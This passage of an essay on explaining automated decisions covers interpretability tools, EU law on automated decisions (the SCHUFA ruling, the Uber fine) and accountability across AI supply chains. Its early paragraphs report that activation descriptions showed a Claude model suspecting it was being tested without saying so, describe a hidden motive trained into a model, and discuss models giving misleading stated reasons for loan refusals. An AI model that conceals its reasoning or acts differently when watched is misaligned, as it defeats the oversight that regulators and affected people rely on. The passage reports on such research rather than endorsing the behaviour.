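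Lindsey also considers the matter urgent because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The hiring and lending experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and this trend gives no reason to expect newer models to explain their decisions more fully.

Translating activations into text has worked better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method using two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

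In one set of coding tests, these descriptions indicated that a Claude model suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of cases, although it never wrote this in its reasoning. In another experiment, investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 per cent without them.

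That is a large improvement, but investigators still failed most of the time. The descriptions can also be false. One description quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain the phrase. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. According to Lindsey, the company now uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

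*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal traits the model has inferred from context, such as a user's gender. But a model assessing a loan application can infer that the applicant is a woman without this affecting its decision. To find out whether the inference affected the decision, someone has to change the activation and see whether the decision changes.

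Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They compared average activations for texts about different groups to find a direction, u, along which the groups differed. They then replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u,

where v · u measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 and 1, the edit would set the value to 2 for everybody. The difference in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

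The edit also reduced the racial gap when the only clue was the candidate's college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and acted on it. The method requires access to the models' activations, so a bank that rents a model from another company would need that company's help. It also tests only for traits that somebody thinks to look for.

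Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the whole network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, finding out what affected a decision will become easier. But a loan applicant would still need someone to select the few neurons that mattered in her case and explain what they had to do with her loan.

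### What an unfaithful account is good for

Suppose the bank replaces its points rule with a language model that reads the agency's score, the applicant's income and a letter from her. The letter mentions that she volunteers at a mosque. The model refuses the loan and writes that a score of 400 indicates recent trouble with payments. When the bank runs the same file without the sentence about the mosque, the model approves the loan. The bank gets the same results every time it repeats the comparison.

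The stated reason is a respectable one for refusing a loan, but it is badly misleading about the cause, because the loan was approved with the same score once the mosque was gone. Since causes and reasons differ, one might say that the letter justifies the refusal without explaining it.

A score of 400 might justify the refusal, whatever first produced it, if the bank's managers considered that reason, adopted it as their policy and refused everyone with that score. But the bank has just approved an otherwise identical file with a score of 400, so it does not follow the rule that its letter cites. The debt ratio in Arcuschin and colleagues' example is also applied inconsistently. A justification that a decision maker applies only to some people does not show that it treated them fairly, so even someone who wants only a justification needs to know how the system decides similar cases.

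An unfaithful account may also give useful advice by accident. If the model writes that the applicant needs a score of 530, the bank can change the score in her file and run the model several times to see whether it approves her. The result is worth passing on to her, but the model's prediction is worth little without that test. The account may even help her correct her data, since a letter that attributes the refusal to her payment record gives her a reason to check that record.

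The account doesn't help anyone challenge discrimination, and it may do harm, because a woman who reads a sensible paragraph about her credit score has less reason to suspect that anything else affected the decision. It also doesn't meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

### Officials also give reasons after the fact

One could reply that people do the same. A loan officer may reject an applicant out of dislike for her accent and sincerely write that her income is too low, so the earlier complaint about a double standard has some force here.

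But the bank can submit the same file to a model many times, with and without the sentence about the mosque. If each run starts afresh, no memory of earlier runs will affect it. The bank can't test an officer this way, because an officer who saw the file twice would remember it. Since the model test is fairly cheap, a bank has less excuse for accepting a model's explanation without checking it than for accepting an honest employee's.

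Giving a reason also commits a person in a way that it does not commit a model. An officer who has refused someone because of a score of 400 can be questioned about it, and may feel bound to treat the next applicant with that score the same way. A language model that starts fresh with each file has no record of the reasons it gave last time unless the bank supplies one. A model's bias also affects everyone whose file it processes, which can be many more people than one officer's prejudice would affect. At a lender with 200,000 applicants a year, a difference of 3.7 percentage points in approval rates between two equally large groups would mean 3,700 fewer approvals in one of them.

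The comparison favours the model in one respect. Requiring a model to reason before it decides may make some decisions fairer, even when the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached them. Karvonen and Marks found that when three leading models had to answer only yes or no, a description of the company produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the instructions also told the models to be highly selective. These results run against the argument by Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that having to give reasons makes officials more careful but has no such effect on a program.

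## Who must explain a decision that several parties make together?

A bank can test its own language model by running the same file twice, but it can seldom do this with a score that another company supplies. In the loan case, the credit agency knows how it calculated the score of 400, and the bank knows how it used that score. If the applicant asks why she did not get the loan, the agency can reply that the bank made the decision, and the bank can reply that it does not know how the agency calculates its scores. A real credit agency gave much the same reply to a woman in Germany, whose case went to the CJEU.

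### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its customers how likely people are to make their payments. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group's members have. The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

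OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she considered incorrect. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

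On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated processing. The score also affected people seriously enough, because the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

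The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal alone had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had the information OQ wanted but no duty under Article 15 to explain it. The lender might have had the duty but could not have explained the score, because a lender "generally does not have" this information. Companies could also have avoided Article 22 by dividing a decision among themselves.

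In the ruling, the CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores are decisive needs an exception, such as a national law that authorises the scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorises it, because the relevant provision covers using scores, not producing them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

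### Does the bank draw strongly on the score?

Under the bank's points rule, an applicant with a score of 400 needs 6,000 euros a month to qualify, while someone with a score of 560 needs only 2,000. If few people earn 6,000 euros, a score of 400 almost always leads to refusal, and the loan applicant has a good claim against the agency. Her claim is stronger if the bank also refuses everyone with a score under 450, since no income could then make up for her score.

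But whether the agency has made a "decision" depends on how much weight its customer gives the score. If another lender gave the same score very little weight, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, even though it had done the same calculation. She may not know how heavily the bank relied on the score until somebody explains the refusal, so she may need part of the explanation to prove that she is entitled to the rest.

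The ruling also leaves part of the gap open, because it does not cover the agency when a lender gives a score some weight but does not draw strongly on it. The new consumer credit directive makes the lender responsible for an explanation in such cases, but the lender cannot explain how the score was calculated because it still doesn't know.

### What courts and regulators have done since

Authorities have used Article 22 against credit scoring several times since the ruling. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three later cases. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German administrative court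 ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes, which suggests that Article 22 can matter well outside banking.

In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) argues that a series of small automated steps can together fall under Article 22 even if no single step would. He builds on a question that Binns and Veale raised in 2021 about whether the results of a process with several stages should be judged significant separately or together. One of his examples is the food delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked its riders automatically and used the ranking to control access to busy shifts. The Italian data protection authority applied Article 22 because the pattern of shift allocation affected riders' earnings,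 although no single shift was decisive.

The loan case could develop in a similar way. Suppose the applicant applies to two other banks after the first refuses her. Each application lowers her score by 20 points, so it falls from 400 to 360, and the income she would need at the first bank rises from 6,000 to 7,000 euros a month. An authority that looked at each refusal separately would miss the effect of the later applications on the first bank's requirement.

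Most of the decisions that Mike discusses predate the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, so they are better evidence of how authorities understood Article 22 before the judgment than of how they have applied its test since. They also agree less than he suggests. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had breached Article 22 by fining drivers automatically. But it did not apply Article 22 to Uber's temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which it considered reversible, or to the automated allocation of rides.

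Mike explains such results by distinguishing between passing someone over and judging her. A driver who is passed over for one ride keeps her standing on the platform, whereas a fine or a lower ranking changes how the system treats her from then on. A credit score is clearly a judgment, like the fine. But the distinction is hard to reconcile with his argument about accumulation, because a program could pass over a driver a thousand times without recording a judgment about her. A foundation now alleges in *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* that Uber's automated ride allocation and pay-setting do breach Article 22.

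### When human review is real

Since Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company may try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo notes. The cases in Mike's article show what authorities look for.

A Portuguese university planned to use software that would watch students through their webcams during exams and estimate how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that professors would make the final decisions. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority rejected this argument. The university had not told professors how to interpret the scores or what criteria to apply, so they might routinely approve the system's results.

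In a 2023 case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, the company said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept this as enough because Uber could not show what the reviewers had done. It ordered the company to disclose how it had reached the decisions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) records that an Amsterdam court later ordered Uber to pay drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply.

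Spain's data protection authority reached the opposite conclusion about Caixabank in 2021. It found that Article 22 did not apply, because the bank's employees used their own judgment when they set prices and granted credit with the help of customer profiles. It still fined the bank a total of 6 million euros, partly because the bank had not told customers enough about the profiles.

Mike takes a demanding test from Metikoš and Ausloos, under which a reviewer must be able to understand the program's output, hear from the person concerned, and reach a different conclusion. He also cites Sarra, who would require the company to prove that somebody intervened in the particular case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Sarra's requirement seems too strict if it means the reviewer must disagree with the program, because an officer who studies a file for an hour and agrees with the refusal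 has still reviewed it. It makes more sense to ask whether she could have changed the result and what she did to find out whether she should.

In the loan case, an officer who sees only the total of 512 and the threshold of 640 can do no more than compare them. To review the refusal, she would need the payment record behind the score of 400, a chance to hear from the applicant, and authority to approve a loan when the total is below the threshold. She might then notice that the missed payment belonged to someone with a different date of birth.

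She would also need time. At a lender that refuses 200,000 people a year, spending five minutes on each refusal would take about 16,700 hours, or about a year's work for ten employees. One employee reviewing them all would have about 30 seconds for each. The lender could count how often its reviewers overturn a decision, but a low rate might only mean that the program is accurate. It would learn more by planting a few files with known errors and seeing whether reviewers found them. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule a program and to use it when warranted, PPC Land reports.

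A genuine review creates a new stage that needs explaining. If the officer gives weight to something the formula ignores, only she can say what it was, so the bank has to record her reasons at the time. The review can also weaken the applicant's legal protection. Sarra points out that meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so the applicant loses the right to contest it and may have only the narrower right to explanation in the AI Act. Borrowers are better protected than job candidates here, because the credit directive still applies when a person takes part in the decision.

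### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty yet under Article 22, over decisions that the authority says nobody reviewed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, posted on 8 October, gives the official summary.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently blocked them if the ratings stayed low. While an account was blocked, the driver earned nothing through Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

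The authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in them. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, says in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own, and that a human should have reviewed Uber's decisions first.

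Uber has stopped the practices that the authority objected to, but it has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who calls the fine disproportionate and says that Uber's policies include human reviews. Such policies are weak evidence that a review took place in a particular case, and Uber had already failed to prove that its reviewers in Kraków had carried one out.

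The authority also treated temporary blocks as serious enough to fall under Article 22, which the Amsterdam District Court had declined to do in 2021. The authority's view seems better, at least for long suspensions, because even if Uber reopens a driver's account, she has lost weeks when she could have been earning.

### Why the party that must explain often cannot

Uber ran the software that blocked its drivers, so only Uber could have owed them an explanation. Many companies, however, use other firms' products to make decisions. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot observes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies commonly log what they send to a supplier's AI service and what they get back, but not the settings and steps that produced the answer.

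Suppose the agency in the loan case uses a language model to find and read people's payment records before it applies its formula. The bank's log shows that the bank sent the applicant's name and received a score of 400. The table gives examples of what might be missing from the log.

| Missing record | What it might contain | What the bank cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Since the decision, the agency has raised the deduction for each credit application from 20 points to 30 | Why the same file now produces a score of 370 |
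| Prompt (the instructions to the language model) | "Count disputed debts as missed payments" | Whether the applicant had disputed the debt |
| Retrieved documents | The payment records that a search for her name produced | Whether one of them belonged to a stranger |
| Threshold | The agency accepts a record as hers if a program rates the match at least 90 per cent likely | Whether the match was nearly certain or only just good enough |
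| Later processing | The agency rounds scores down to a multiple of 50 | Whether the original score was 400 or 445 |

The agency may have lost some of this evidence too. Suppliers update and replace their models, and without version records there may be no way to tell which configuration produced a contested result.

The bank also cannot work backwards from the score to the person's record, even with the agency's original formula. A person gets 400 points if she missed a payment 12 months ago and has made 3 recent applications, if she missed one 8 months ago and has made 2, or if she missed one 4 months ago and has made 1. Different inputs can lead to the same output, so the output doesn't show which inputs produced it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, identify this as a general obstacle to tracing results through *AI supply chains*,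 the networks of companies that provide models, data and tools to one another.

They examine who takes part in these networks and what can go wrong for the participants. They ask whether explaining a result that several models produce together requires combining the models' separate explanations or whether the last model's is enough, and whether either would be accurate. They leave these questions open and find few or no standards for explaining or tracing results across companies.

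The last model's explanation is enough if the person needs to know only what happened at that stage. In the loan case, it would not help the applicant find the stranger's missed payment, because the bank's stage receives only the number 400. The last stage may also have had little effect on the result.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues also describe how no one may end up taking responsibility. A supplier's update may introduce an error into a customer's product without the customer knowing or being able to reverse it. The customer then blames the supplier, the supplier blames the way the customer used the model, and the person affected goes from one support desk to another. Where a few large suppliers dominate, they can also insist on contracts that disclaim responsibility. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but OQ's experience with SCHUFA fits it well.

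### Three ways to divide the duty

A law could require the bank to explain the whole decision, each company to explain its own stage, or the agency to pass its explanation to the bank.

Making the bank explain everything gives the applicant a single place to ask. It also gives the bank a reason to choose an agency that explains its scores. A small bank may have no influence over a dominant agency, but if every lender had the same duty, an agency that refused to cooperate could lose all its customers. Until the agency cooperates, though, the bank can report only that 400 and 112 add up to 512. If it has to say more, it may guess, and tell the applicant that her credit applications were the main problem when the missed payment counted against her more.

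The SCHUFA judgment comes closest to making each company explain its own stage. The duty then falls on the company that has the evidence, and the agency doesn't have to reveal its method to the bank. The agency can also correct the applicant's file when she writes to it. But she has to find both companies and combine their answers herself, which may be difficult. If the bank sets its screen at 450 points, the agency could truthfully tell her how to reach that score without knowing that her total would still be too low. In a longer chain, she might have to write to companies she has never heard of.

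If the agency has to pass its explanation to the bank, the bank can combine the two accounts and send the applicant one letter. The bank could tell her how the missed payment affected both the screen and the total, provided the companies have agreed on a common method. It would still have to trust the agency's figures. It would also learn when she last missed a payment, although it had bought only a score. The agency could avoid this by sending those details straight to her, with a reference number that links them to the bank's letter.

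| Arrangement | What the applicant would learn | How she could get the stranger's payment removed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank explains everything | The bank's calculation, and whatever it can find out about the score | She asks the bank, which has to persuade the agency | The bank may not know why the score is low |
| Each company explains its own stage | How the agency reached 400 and what the bank did with it, in separate letters | She asks the agency directly | Nobody has to explain how the stages combine |
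| The agency passes its explanation on | How her payment record, credit applications and income led to the refusal | She recognises the error in the bank's letter and asks either company | The bank cannot easily check what the agency tells it |

A combination would probably serve the applicant best. The bank would answer for the decision and explain how the stages fit together, because it chose to use the score and knows how it did so. The agency would have to supply its part of the explanation and keep the records behind it. The applicant would keep the right to approach the agency directly, so that she could raise a mistake in her file without going through the bank.

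The law would also have to cover an agency that sends no explanation. Excusing the bank would recreate the gap that the CJEU tried to close, and fining it would still leave the applicant without an explanation. A better rule might require the bank to decide again without the unexplained score, much as the judge in the Houston case suggested that the school district could stop using its secret ratings. The bank could not just leave the score out of its formula, because an applicant would then need 16,000 euros a month to reach 640 points. It would have to use another agency or have an officer assess the payment record. This rule would give banks good reason to settle what an agency must explain before buying its scores.
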